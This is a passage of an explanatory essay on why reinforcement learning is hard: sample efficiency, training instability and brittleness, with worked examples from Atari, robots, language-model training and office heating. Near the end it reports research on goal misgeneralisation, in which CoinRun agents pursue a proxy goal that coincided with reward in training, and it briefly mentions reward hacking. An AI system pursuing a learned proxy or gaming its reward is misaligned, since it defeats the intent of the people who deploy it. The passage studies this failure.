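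For an office building this is a good trade, because a week of computing costs much less than a winter of badly chosen temperatures. A robot has less time to compute, since it has to pick its next movement within a fraction of a second. Wang and colleagues compared their agent, EfficientZero V2, with TD-MPC2 on simulated robots with joint readings. EfficientZero V2 scores nearly as well, though it predicts only 32 states when it plans and TD-MPC2 predicts 9,216.

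The two hours also exclude the play that went into designing the agents. Schwarzer and colleagues ran each version of BBF 15 times on each of the 26 games to judge which ingredients mattered. That is 390 runs, or about 720 hours of play, per version. A company with one building can't choose its settings this way and has to hope that settings from elsewhere will work. There is some reason for hope, because BBF's ingredients also helped on 29 games outside the test, though these were also Atari games.

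### Robots

Simulated robots now learn with much less experience than in Irpan's account. EfficientZero V2 averaged 723 points out of 1,000 over 20 control tasks after 50,000 to 100,000 steps when given joint readings. When given camera images, it averaged 726 after 100,000 to 200,000 steps. The tasks aren't identical to those Irpan described, but these step counts are close to the bottom of his range.

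Researchers have often trained physical robots in simulation to reduce the experience they need on real hardware. OpenAI's robot hand, which learned to solve a Rubik's cube in 2019, trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience. In an example from the same year cited by Behdin and colleagues, James and colleagues trained a robot to grasp objects with 5,000 real attempts, where earlier work had used 580,000. At ten seconds per grasp, that is 14 hours of continuous work instead of 67 days. But they had first trained the robot in simulation, so the 5,000 attempts were only part of its experience. Simulation helps only where a good enough simulator exists, and matching the simulator to the robot is a separate problem.

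Demonstrations also reduce the need for experience. A robot that has seen a plug go into a socket doesn't have to discover by random movement that this earns a reward. Ter, Adetifa and Udekwe (2025), in *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems*, note that most algorithms need millions of interactions, which take a long time and wear out the hardware. They recommend demonstrations as one remedy, for safety as well as efficiency.

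In 2024, Jianlan Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, combined demonstrations with a vision network pretrained on ordinary images. A person watched the robot arm practise and took over the controls when it went wrong. In one to two and a half hours, the arm learned tasks such as fitting a memory module into a computer's circuit board, with close to perfect success. This is probably the best evidence that sample complexity no longer rules out learning on a real robot. However, each run taught the robot only one task and required someone's attention throughout. An office heating system that makes four decisions an hour would make only ten in two and a half hours, so its owner couldn't expect it to learn that quickly.

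### Learning from a fixed record

Offline reinforcement learning collects no new experience. An off-policy method such as Q-learning can in principle train on a building's logs and find a better policy than the operators used. If one operator was good at heating the building in the morning and another at saving energy in the afternoon, the method could combine their strengths, which simply imitating either operator wouldn't do.

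Q-learning updates each estimate using the action that looks best in the next state, but the logs may not contain that action. Suppose that on cold mornings the operators always chose 20 °C, which has a true value of −4. Ten other settings were never tried, and each has a true value of −5. The network estimates their values from similar situations, with errors of about 1 in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 too high on average, so the best-looking untried setting appears to be worth about −3.5, which is higher than the value of 20 °C.

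An agent that could act would try the setting, get a poor reward and correct its estimate. An offline agent can't try it, so the error goes uncorrected. The agent also uses the inflated −3.5 to update its estimates for earlier states, which spreads the error through the value function.

Conservative methods deal with this by making the agent pessimistic about actions the record doesn't contain. Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the usual training error:

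$$\alpha\,\big(\text{average } Q \text{ of actions the policy prefers}\;-\;\text{average } Q \text{ of actions in the record}\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training reduces this quantity, so it lowers the values of actions that the policy tends to choose but that are missing from the record, and raises the values of recorded actions. Other methods directly restrict the policy to actions similar to the recorded ones.

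In the example, a penalty of 2 on untried settings would lower the apparent −3.5 to −5.5, and the agent would correctly stay with 20 °C. But if one of the untried settings really were better, with a value of −3, the same penalty would lower it to −5 and the agent would not choose it. If the operators never preheated the building, a cautious agent won't either, however much preheating would help. The designer also has to choose $\alpha$, and can't tell from the logs alone which value gives the best policy in the building.

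Schwarzer and colleagues add that a policy learned offline may fail in situations that differ from the record, and that its performance may stay limited until it can interact with the environment. A natural compromise is to train offline first and then allow a short period of careful practice. The building then starts with a reasonable policy, and the practice can focus on the few untried actions that look promising.

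### Starting from a pretrained model

Language models start from the largest record of past behaviour. Much of their pretraining text contains worked problems, programs and explanations, so before reinforcement learning begins, a model can already solve some of the problems it will practise on.

The 20-press lock from the previous section shows how much this matters. An agent that presses at random gets each press right half the time and opens the lock about once in a million attempts. If earlier training had raised its accuracy to 95% per press, it would open the lock 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$), and even at 90% it would succeed 12% of the time. A moderate improvement at each step greatly raises the chance of getting the whole sequence right, and an answer from a language model may have thousands of steps.

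Frequent success also makes each attempt more informative. At a success rate of 36%, each attempt at the lock gives 0.94 bits of information on average, more than 40,000 times as much as with random presses. This supports the reply that a strong pretrained model can improve quickly from a few relevant bits. It also explains why training on groups of answers works for such a model, because nearly every group will contain both successes and failures.

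Toby Ord's argument that reinforcement learning is inefficient still applies as tasks get longer, because pretraining can raise the success rate, but each pass/fail result still provides at most one bit of information.

Scaling experiments suggest that more reinforcement learning brings predictable gains up to a point. In 2025, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing ways to train language models with reinforcement learning. As computing increased, performance followed an S-shaped curve, rising steeply and then levelling off. Some design choices changed the level that performance reached, while many others changed only how quickly it got there. So Ord is right that the computing needed for further gains can rise sharply, but this doesn't mean that the early gains need a lot of it.

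Pretraining still requires a large amount of experience in total, in the form of trillions of tokens, most of which people wrote for other purposes. It reduces the new data needed for each task by reusing this text across many tasks, and the reduction is greatest for tasks people have written a lot about. Nobody has written down how a particular office building responds to its boiler, so a pretrained model would still need some data from that building.

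### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system copes with a task it hasn't seen before. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 as a collection of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. The best AI model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects every tested model to the games in the same way.

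These percentages measure efficiency as well as success. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) explains that the scoring compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level it clears with the number human players take, and squares the ratio:

$$\text{level score}=\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent actions}}\right)^2$$

An agent that clears a level with twice as many actions as the human players scores 25% on that level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Levels it doesn't clear score zero, and later levels count for more. If Astra had cleared every level with the same ratio of actions to the human players', its 62.7% would mean that it took about 26% more actions than they did. But it could also have got that score by matching people on some levels and failing others. Computation between actions doesn't lower the score.

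The jump from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months therefore shows a real fall in the number of actions these models need in a new game, but it is poor evidence that reinforcement learning itself has become efficient. Astra had finished training before the test and its parameters stayed fixed, so what it learned about a game existed only in its context, the text and images it could refer back to.

On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The model was the same in both tests, with no further training on reward, so the difference came from better handling of what it had already seen. This suggests that Astra used prior knowledge efficiently. Reinforcement learning may well have helped it acquire that knowledge, including the habit of testing what each button does, but the score doesn't count the experience this took.

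Agents that update themselves while playing have had more mixed results. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* compares an agent whose world model keeps learning during the game with a version whose model stays frozen. Both played each of the 25 public games ten times, with 1,000 actions per run. Learning during play raised the share of runs that cleared the first level by 40 to 100 percentage points in six games and lowered it by 10 to 70 points in four. It made no difference in the other 15.

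The comparison with people has the same complication, because human players bring years of experience with objects, screens and other games. Someone who wants to use an agent in a new setting may not mind where its knowledge came from, as long as it needs little experience there. But prior knowledge reduces the experience an agent needs only to the extent that the new setting resembles what it has already learned, so the number of actions it needed in a game doesn't show how much experience it would need with a boiler or in a hospital ward.

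## Why training runs fail or give different results

Even with plenty of experience, training can go wrong in three ways, all of which people call instability. Value estimates can diverge, growing far beyond any reward the agent could collect. A policy can collapse, getting much worse after a long period of improvement. And runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, can give very different results. These problems have different causes and remedies, but one can lead to another. For example, an agent with absurd value estimates will probably choose bad actions.

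### Estimates that diverge

Bootstrapping means correcting one estimate using another. Q-learning does this at every step by using the estimated value of the best next action, so it doesn't have to wait for the end of the episode. Bootstrapping also spreads an error in one state's value to the states before it. This usually does little harm, because the agent soon reaches the later state and corrects its value too.

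Bootstrapping can seriously harm training when the agent also uses function approximation and off-policy data. With function approximation, the agent computes all its values from shared weights, as a neural network does, so correcting the value of one state changes the values of others. With off-policy data, the agent may rarely or never update the states whose values it relies on. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, call the combination of all three the deadly triad.

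John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published a tiny example in 1997, which van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, use to explain the problem. There are two states, and the first leads to the second. The agent has a single weight $w$, and it estimates the value of the first state as $w$ and that of the second as $2w$. All rewards are zero, so the right answer is $w = 0$. Suppose the data contains only the step from the first state to the second. With a step size of $\alpha$, each update is

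$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(0 + \gamma \cdot 2w - w) = w\,[\,1+\alpha(2\gamma-1)\,]$$

For any discount factor above 0.5, the factor in square brackets is greater than 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 1.098, so $w$ grows more than 11,000-fold in 100 updates. Each update raises the first state's value toward the second's, but both depend on $w$, so the second value rises twice as fast and the gap widens.

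Updates in the second state would pull $w$ back down. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) uses a version of the example in which the second state always leads back to itself. Each update in that state multiplies $w$ by 0.996, so it takes about 24 of them to undo one update in the first state. An agent learning from its own behaviour would make enough of these updates, because it would pass through the first state once and then stay in the second. But if the data contained both states equally often, $w$ would still diverge.

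According to *Reinforcement Learning*, on-policy data is enough to guarantee that this kind of learning converges when values are weighted sums of features. The book attributes the divergence to bootstrapping methods, which typically don't minimise any fixed quantity because the target moves whenever the weights do. Convergence is less certain with neural networks, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, cites a case in which on-policy training also diverged. On-policy learning also needs a lot of new experience, because old data is off-policy. Agents such as BBF learn from little experience by replaying old data many times.

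### What the usual remedies repair

A target network is a second copy of the value network. The agent uses it only for bootstrapping and refreshes it from time to time, so a correction no longer shifts the target immediately. In the two-state example, $w$ then settles at 1.98 times its copied value until the next refresh, after which it nearly doubles again. With a refresh every 1,000 updates, $w$ would take about 14,000 updates to grow 11,000-fold, compared with 100 without a target network. The target network therefore slows the divergence in this example but doesn't prevent it. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) examines in theory whether target networks can prevent divergence when values are weighted sums of features.

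Double estimators deal with the overestimation that arises because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, as in the example of the ten untried thermostat settings. In double Q-learning, one network picks the next action and another supplies its value. If their errors are independent, an action that one network overrates by luck gets an unbiased value from the other. In practice the other network is usually the target network, an older copy of the first, so the two share some errors. Double estimators can't fix the two-state example, because the agent there has no choice of action and this kind of overestimation can't occur.

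Van Hasselt and colleagues tested these remedies on 57 Atari games, running each of 336 combinations of settings three times per game. They limited the rewards so that no true value could exceed 100, and counted a run as diverging if any estimate did. Plain Q-learning diverged in 61% of runs. With separate networks to pick and value the next action, the rate was 33% when the value came from the network in training and about 10% when it came from the target network.

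The rest of the experiment varied the parts of the triad. Plain Q-learning diverged in 94% of runs when it bootstrapped after every step, but in only 21% when it added up ten actual rewards first. Replaying surprising steps more often, which makes the data more off-policy, raised the divergence rate for double Q-learning from 2% to 23%. With plain Q-learning, larger networks diverged more often than small ones (67% of runs versus 53%), although van Hasselt and colleagues had expected them to be more stable. The larger networks nevertheless played better.

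The estimates did not grow without limit in any of these runs. Many rose above a million and then fell back to plausible values. The estimates in the two-state example do the same if the agent has a second weight to adjust. Agents with unrealistic estimates mostly played badly, although a few played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, presumably because an agent only needs to rank its actions correctly. So the deadly triad does cause bad results in deep reinforcement learning, but the runaway growth of the textbook example seems to be rare.

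Other methods limit how far the policy can move. The best known is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from 2017, which trains the policy to increase

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

$A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the action did than expected, and $\rho$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function replaces any $\rho$ outside the stated range with the nearest limit. Suppose the old policy chose 21 °C on 10% of cold mornings and this did better than expected. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability to 12% increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing until the agent has collected new data. This keeps the new policy close to the old one, because data collected under the old policy are a poor guide to a very different one. Clipping doesn't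 correct a wrong advantage, so an agent with bad estimates will still move in the wrong direction, though in smaller steps.

### Policies that collapse

After a bad update in supervised training, the next batch of labelled examples tends to correct the program. A reinforcement learning agent may not recover as easily, because its next batch comes from the policy that the bad update produced.

Suppose a heating agent has learned to preheat an office, but stops after a run of mild mornings. If it keeps only its recent experience, the preheated mornings gradually drop out of its memory, and its estimates of what preheating would achieve become guesses. The worse policy therefore produces less useful data, which makes it harder for the agent to relearn preheating. Occasional random actions help, but one random warm setting at six in the morning doesn't show the agent what two hours of preheating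 would do.

Irpan suspects that a similar loop explains runs that never start improving. A policy that happens on good examples early improves quickly, while one that doesn't becomes increasingly confident that anything else it tries will fail. He describes a simulated two-legged robot that was rewarded for forward speed and ended up moving along on its back. He guesses that it first found that falling forward earned more reward than standing still, and then that a flip earned slightly more. By then, the robot would have had to get up before it could learn to run.

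A collapse can also be sudden. Interconnects' *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (2021), a newsletter article, notes that an agent may solve a task at one iteration and do nothing intelligent at the next, after only a few more data points and updates. The size of the agent's memory matters because an agent with too small a memory forgets data it still needs, while one with too large a memory trains on data that no longer applies. Engineers also save copies of the policy during training so they can return to the best one. This works well in a simulator, but if the policy controls the heating in an occupied building, people have already been cold by the time anyone restores the old version. Restoring a saved copy also doesn't help with loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn anything new.

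### Results that depend on the seed

Irpan's clearest example of seed variance is a pendulum that the agent has to balance upright. The agent receives three numbers and chooses one, the torque, and the reward rises steadily as the pendulum gets closer to vertical. Few tasks are easier, yet three of ten runs that differed only in their random seed failed. If a supervised program did no better than chance 30% of the time, Irpan would be confident that it had a bug. With reinforcement learning, he couldn't tell whether the cause was a bug, bad settings or bad luck.

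In 2018, Peter Henderson and colleagues showed how easily this could mislead researchers. They ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. They also found, as Irpan notes, that multiplying the reward by a constant or switching to another implementation of the same algorithm could change performance considerably.

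In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues compared PPO with its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization. They looked at nine details of PPO's code other than clipping, its central idea, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. PPO's advantage over its predecessor had been credited to clipping, but most of it came from these details.

A year later, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues examined Atari 100k, the test with two hours of play per game. They ran five agents 100 times on each of the 26 games and found that comparisons based on the usual handful of runs were often unreliable. They recommended reporting uncertainty ranges and the interquartile mean, which Feigenbaum and colleagues later used.

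Two studies of language models from 2026 show much less variation:

- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation between seeds was below 0.5 percentage points for a model with 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1 point for one with 7 billion.
- *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical training runs of an agent with 8 billion parameters. They agreed to within about 2 points, while reinforcement learning had improved the model by about 5.

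The number of runs a comparison needs depends on the spread between seeds. The usual formula for comparing two averages is

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds, $\delta$ is the size of the gain, and $n$ is the number of runs of each version. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the conventional 5% significance level. If the standard deviation were 5 points, detecting a gain of 2 points would take about 100 runs of each version. With 0.5 points, two runs of each would in principle be enough.

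Some of the variation in results comes from the evaluation itself. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training on one or a few GPUs, describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when Verma expanded it from 36 samples to 500. If a model gets half the answers right, its score has a standard error of about 8 points on 36 questions and about 2 points on 500, not counting any variation between training runs.

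The spread is probably smaller because all the runs start from the same competent model. Irpan's pendulum agents started from random weights, so some may have had worse starting points than others. But three runs are too few to rule out occasional failures. A method that failed 30% of the time, like Irpan's, would still succeed in all three runs about a third of the time.

### Why one building can't have ten seeds

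In a simulator, a 30% failure rate is a nuisance because an engineer can start ten runs at once and keep the best. The chance that all ten fail is about six in a million.

A team with one building would have to do the runs one after another. If each took a winter, the comparison would take ten years, and about three of the runs would fail with people in the building. The comparison also wouldn't be fair, because the team can't return the building to its starting conditions between runs. The best-performing seed might have had the mildest weather or the fewest tenants. Shorter runs would save time but make the results noisier.

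The team could sensibly train ten policies in a simulator and install the best one, but the policy that works best in the simulator may not work best in the building. A website with millions of users is in a better position because it can test ten versions on separate groups of users at the same time and in the same conditions.

Selecting a trained policy also works much better if the policy is then frozen than if it keeps learning. Once a frozen policy has passed its tests, no update can make it worse, although the world around it may change. If the policy keeps learning in use, every later update could make it worse. Instability is mostly a problem during development for companies that freeze their policies after training, but it remains a risk after deployment for companies whose systems keep learning.

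### Language models that stop exploring

GRPO, which compares groups of answers to the same question, has no learned value function and doesn't bootstrap, so it can't diverge the way the two-state example does. Long training runs on language models still collapse, for reasons involving how varied the model's answers are and where its data comes from.

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its choices. It is high when several next tokens are about equally likely and near zero when the model is almost certain of one. Some decline during training is desirable, because a model that has learned the right answer should be fairly sure of it. Entropy collapse is a decline that comes too early, before the model has found the better solutions. The model then writes nearly the same answer 16 times, which leaves GRPO with nothing to compare. In 2025, Ganqu Cui and colleagues found that performance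 rose as entropy fell, and reached a fixed ceiling when entropy reached zero.

Clipping contributes to the problem. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60% before the agent collects new data, but a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Rare alternatives therefore become more likely only slowly, even when they work. DAPO, the method that discards uninformative groups, also raises the upper limit but not the lower one, a change known as Clip-Higher. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) included Clip-Higher in their starting recipe because it had become a standard defence against entropy collapse.

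Clip-Higher alone isn't always enough, as Verma found when he trained a search agent. The agent's entropy collapsed at step 30, and in his next two versions it exploded instead. In the fifth version he used Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues that blocks updates to some of the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. The entropy still swung up and down, but by smaller and smaller amounts. This is one person's experience with a small budget, but it suggests that the balance can be quite delicate.

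### Stale data and mismatched software

Generating answers takes much longer than updating the model. In a typical run, Khatri and colleagues used 64 GPUs to generate text and 16 to train on it. If the training GPUs waited for every answer before each update, many GPUs would sit idle, so developers run generation and training at the same time. The model then trains on answers from a slightly older version of itself, which makes the data off-policy.

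Moderate staleness seems manageable. Khatri and colleagues compared one arrangement, in which the generators produced a large batch of answers and the trainers made several updates from it, with another called PipelineRL. In PipelineRL, the generators received new parameters after every update, even in the middle of an answer, and the trainers waited if they got too far ahead. Both arrangements reached about the same final performance, but PipelineRL needed less compute. It worked best when the trainers were allowed to get up to eight updates ahead.

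Data that should be on-policy is slightly off-policy even if the model that generates it and the model being trained have identical parameters. Developers generate text with one program, chosen for its speed, and train with another. The two programs do the same calculation in a different order and round differently. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, while adding 0.4 to 0.4 first and then adding 100 gives 101. Over billions of operations, such differences give the same token slightly different probabilities in the two programs.

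*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether a mismatch between the generator's and the trainer's probabilities can ruin a run by itself. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics, once with a standard generator and once with a generator whose probabilities matched the trainer's exactly, and kept everything else the same. With the standard generator, the model improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matching generator, the model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a competition score of 0.534.

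In a second experiment, the researchers trained a smaller model with GRPO. With the matching generator, the reward stayed around 0.93. With the standard generator and the common setup in which the trainer recalculates the probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.40, partly recovered, and then dropped to nearly zero after about 1,665 steps. The measured distance between the old and new policies, a common warning signal, looked normal during the early decline. The result held for three seeds, but nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics.

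Using the generator's own probabilities didn't solve the problem either. In the first ten steps of one run, 17.3% of the tokens moved in the wrong direction, meaning that a token from a good answer became less likely or one from a bad answer became more likely. None did with the matching generator. The training program was improving its own version of the model, and some of the improvement didn't carry over to the version that writes the answers.

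The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks process a token, and the rest of the calculation then differs.

### Remedies for the mismatch

The standard correction is to multiply each token's update by the trainer's probability for the token divided by the generator's. This is right on average, but a few tokens get enormous ratios. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that, in one trained model, the bound on the squared error was more than 20 times as large with the exact correction as without it. Developers therefore cap the ratio and accept some bias.

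A single cap treats tokens unevenly. Suppose the trainer's odds for a token are three times the generator's. For an uncertain token this could mean a probability of 10% where the generator has 3.6%, which is a ratio of 2.8. For a nearly certain one, it could mean 99% where the generator has 97%, a ratio of only 1.02. A cap of 2 would reduce the first ratio and leave the second alone, even though the disagreement is equally large. Yu and colleagues use a cap that depends on the trainer's probability $p$:

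$$1+\lambda(1-p)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the caps for these two tokens are 1.9 and 1.01, so both ratios come down. Of the corrections compared on three mixture-of-experts models, this method had the highest average score over five mathematics tests.

Other developers reduce the mismatch at its source by calculating more precisely. When Khatri and colleagues used higher precision in the model's final layer, the estimated performance ceiling of their early recipe rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The change made little difference in the finished recipe for an 8-billion-parameter model, but it helped again in a larger mixture-of-experts model. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch changes during training and that smaller updates suppress it. The paper therefore proposes repeatedly halving the learning rate on a schedule.

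An exact match removes the cause but requires slower calculations. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* found that capping the ratios of individual tokens and discarding answers with too large a total mismatch together came close to the same result. The study also cites evidence from Martin Marek and Max Ryabinin that PPO's clipping helps against stale data but fails against numerical mismatch. A team that has dealt with one of these problems may therefore still have the other.

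### Whether large runs have become predictable

Khatri and colleagues used their S-shaped curve to forecast the results of long runs from the early stages. It gives the share of problems a model solves after an amount of computing $C$ as

$$R_C = R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_0$ is the share at the start, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. They fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model. It predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the model's performance followed the curve closely up to 100,000 GPU-hours, levelling off near 0.65. Three separate runs of the same recipe at a smaller scale gave ceilings within about 0.015 of each other, which is impressive by the standards of Irpan's pendulum.

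However, the curve used for this forecast can only level off, so it can't represent a run that gets worse. Khatri and colleagues' starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of the answers exceeded the length limit, and a curve fitted before then couldn't have predicted the decline. Large runs have become predictable for recipes that are already stable, but finding such a recipe took many expensive experiments.

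*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that training settings can be predicted too. It reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws as computing increases, so a team could use small runs to choose the settings for a large run. Earlier researchers had found average reward hard to forecast because it didn't change smoothly.

All of this requires being able to repeat the same task many times. Khatri and colleagues leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run when they fit a curve. They measure progress on 1,000 problems from the same collection as the training problems. Their larger runs also improved on separate competition problems, but the curve doesn't predict how well a model will do on other kinds of problems.

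## What happens when the environment changes

Atari agents such as BBF are trained and tested on the same game, so their scores don't measure how well they would play a version with a slightly different paddle. Brittleness, the third obstacle, is visible only when the test differs from the training.

An office heating agent could meet several kinds of change. The owner might install it in the building next door, which has the same boiler but a different layout, making it a new instance of a familiar task. If the agent trained in a simulator, the first real building will differ from the simulator in ways nobody modelled, such as a valve that responds late. The building also changes over the years, so the environment drifts even if the agent never moves. In other fields, such as games or trading, an opponent may study the agent and adapt to it. An agent can also change its environment by its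 own actions. For example, Lyft's matching system moves drivers around a city, and a recommender may alter what its users want.

New settings and opponents call for different remedies. More varied training prepares an agent for a neighboring building, but an opponent will look for situations the training left out.

### Small changes to Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Ken Kansky and colleagues trained A3C, a leading algorithm at the time, on the ordinary game and then tested it on altered versions without further training. When they raised the paddle by a few pixels, A3C averaged 0.6 points from the screen alone and 11.1 when it also received labels for the objects. When they added a wall in the middle of the screen, the averages were 9.6 and 8.0, respectively.

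Their own system learned rules about causes, such as that a brick of a certain colour brings a reward when the ball hits it, and used them to plan. After practising on a smaller version of the game, it averaged 36 points on the ordinary version, 41 with the raised paddle and 35 with the extra wall. It had nothing new to learn because the rules stayed the same when the layout changed.

The comparison is incomplete because Kansky and colleagues don't report how A3C scored on the ordinary game. It had trained on only 200,000 frames, less than an hour of play at Atari speed, so it may not have played well even before the game was changed. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) reports both scores. A3C trained until it scored more than 400 points on the ordinary game, then scored at most 3 on altered versions. Further training the same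 network on the altered versions didn't solve the problem, and in some cases the earlier training did harm.

A3C learns which move to make for each pattern of pixels. As long as the paddle always sits at the same height, training doesn't require it to separate the paddle's height from everything else on the screen. A system that learns causes avoids this problem, but Kansky and colleagues' system had considerable help, because it received a neat list of objects instead of raw images and the game contained no randomness. An office provides no such list, and events there are partly random.

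### How many levels an agent needs

Researchers who alter a game by hand have to decide which alterations are fair. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem with CoinRun, a simple game in which a character runs from left to right past obstacles and collects a coin at the end. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others of the same kind. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, regardless of how many levels it trained on. The results below are for the better of two networks, averaged over five seeds.

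| Levels in training | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

An agent trained on 100 levels performs almost perfectly on them but fails a third of the time on new ones. Training on enough levels closes this gap, but the number needed depends on the task and the network. A weaker network solved only 87.6% of new levels after training on 16,000, and in a maze game the gap closed only at around 128,000 mazes.

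*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to 16 games, a collection called Procgen. Agents needed to train on up to 10,000 levels to close the gap, and larger networks did better on new levels. In another test, agents always played the levels in the same order, much as they would in an Atari game. They got through the first several levels in most games, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

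Training a heating agent on one building is like training a Procgen agent on one level. Good results in that building are weak evidence that the agent will do well in the next one. The Procgen numbers don't apply directly to buildings, because much of the difficulty in Procgen is recognising objects on a screen, which an agent reading a thermometer doesn't have to do.

Even the gap between scores on training levels and new levels can mislead. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) compared trained agents with a player that presses buttons at random. In the game Heist, the agents scored 2.9 on new levels and the random player scored 3.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Longer training raised the agents' score on the training levels to about twice the random player's but did not change their score on new levels. The gap therefore grew because the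 agents improved on the training levels, while they showed no measurable skill on new ones.

A trained policy's score also depends on how it picks its actions. The policy gives each action a probability, and an engineer can have it either draw an action at random from these probabilities or always take the most probable one. In the game Miner, agents that drew at random scored 5.9 on new levels, compared with 1.2 for a random player. The same agents scored 0.6 when they always took the most probable action. Keshari suggests, but has not tested, that always taking the most probable action can keep an agent repeating a failing route that random draws would eventually let it escape. In another game, taking the most probable action scored higher. These agents trained for only 8 million steps, while Cobbe and colleagues recommend 25 million, and longer training might have made them less sensitive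 to this choice. Still, an engineer who freezes a policy and removes its randomness to make it predictable may be deploying a different policy from the one that passed the test.

### Competently pursuing the wrong goal

In CoinRun, the coin always sits at the right-hand end of the level. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then tested them with the coin somewhere else. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level.

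The agents were as competent as before. In training, running to the right had earned exactly the same reward as fetching the coin, and it is probably easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent acts capably in the new environment but earns little reward, because it pursues something that happened to coincide with the reward during training. This differs from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

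A heating agent could fail in either way. Suppose staff always arrived at eight during training, and the company then switched to evening shifts. An agent that lost its competence might turn the boiler on and off at odd times, and someone would soon notice. An agent that had learned to have the building warm by eight would still do so reliably every morning, with nobody there. This could happen even if the reward formula were correct and penalised discomfort only when people were present. Goal misgeneralisation therefore differs from reward hacking, in which the unwanted behaviour scores well.

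To make the distinction exact, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. It might come from an agent pursuing some reward $R$, or from an arbitrary rule with no goal, which they call a device. The probability of the path under the first explanation is

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

where $\eta(R)$ is the probability given to each possible reward beforehand. If the first explanation makes the path more probable than the second does, and the agent still earns little reward, it counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy walking to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal. For a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun the researchers had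 to infer the goal from behaviour.

One test let agents pass through the wall at the end of the level. They reached the wall 114 times and kept running to the right through it every time. Yet the value function gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was present made no clear difference to those estimates. The policy and the value function had learned different wrong goals in the same training run, so an engineer who inspected only the value function would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

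Average scores can hide the problem too. In the replication *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5% because the coin is often on the way. The 3.5-point difference may just reflect the standard agent's better avoidance of obstacles.

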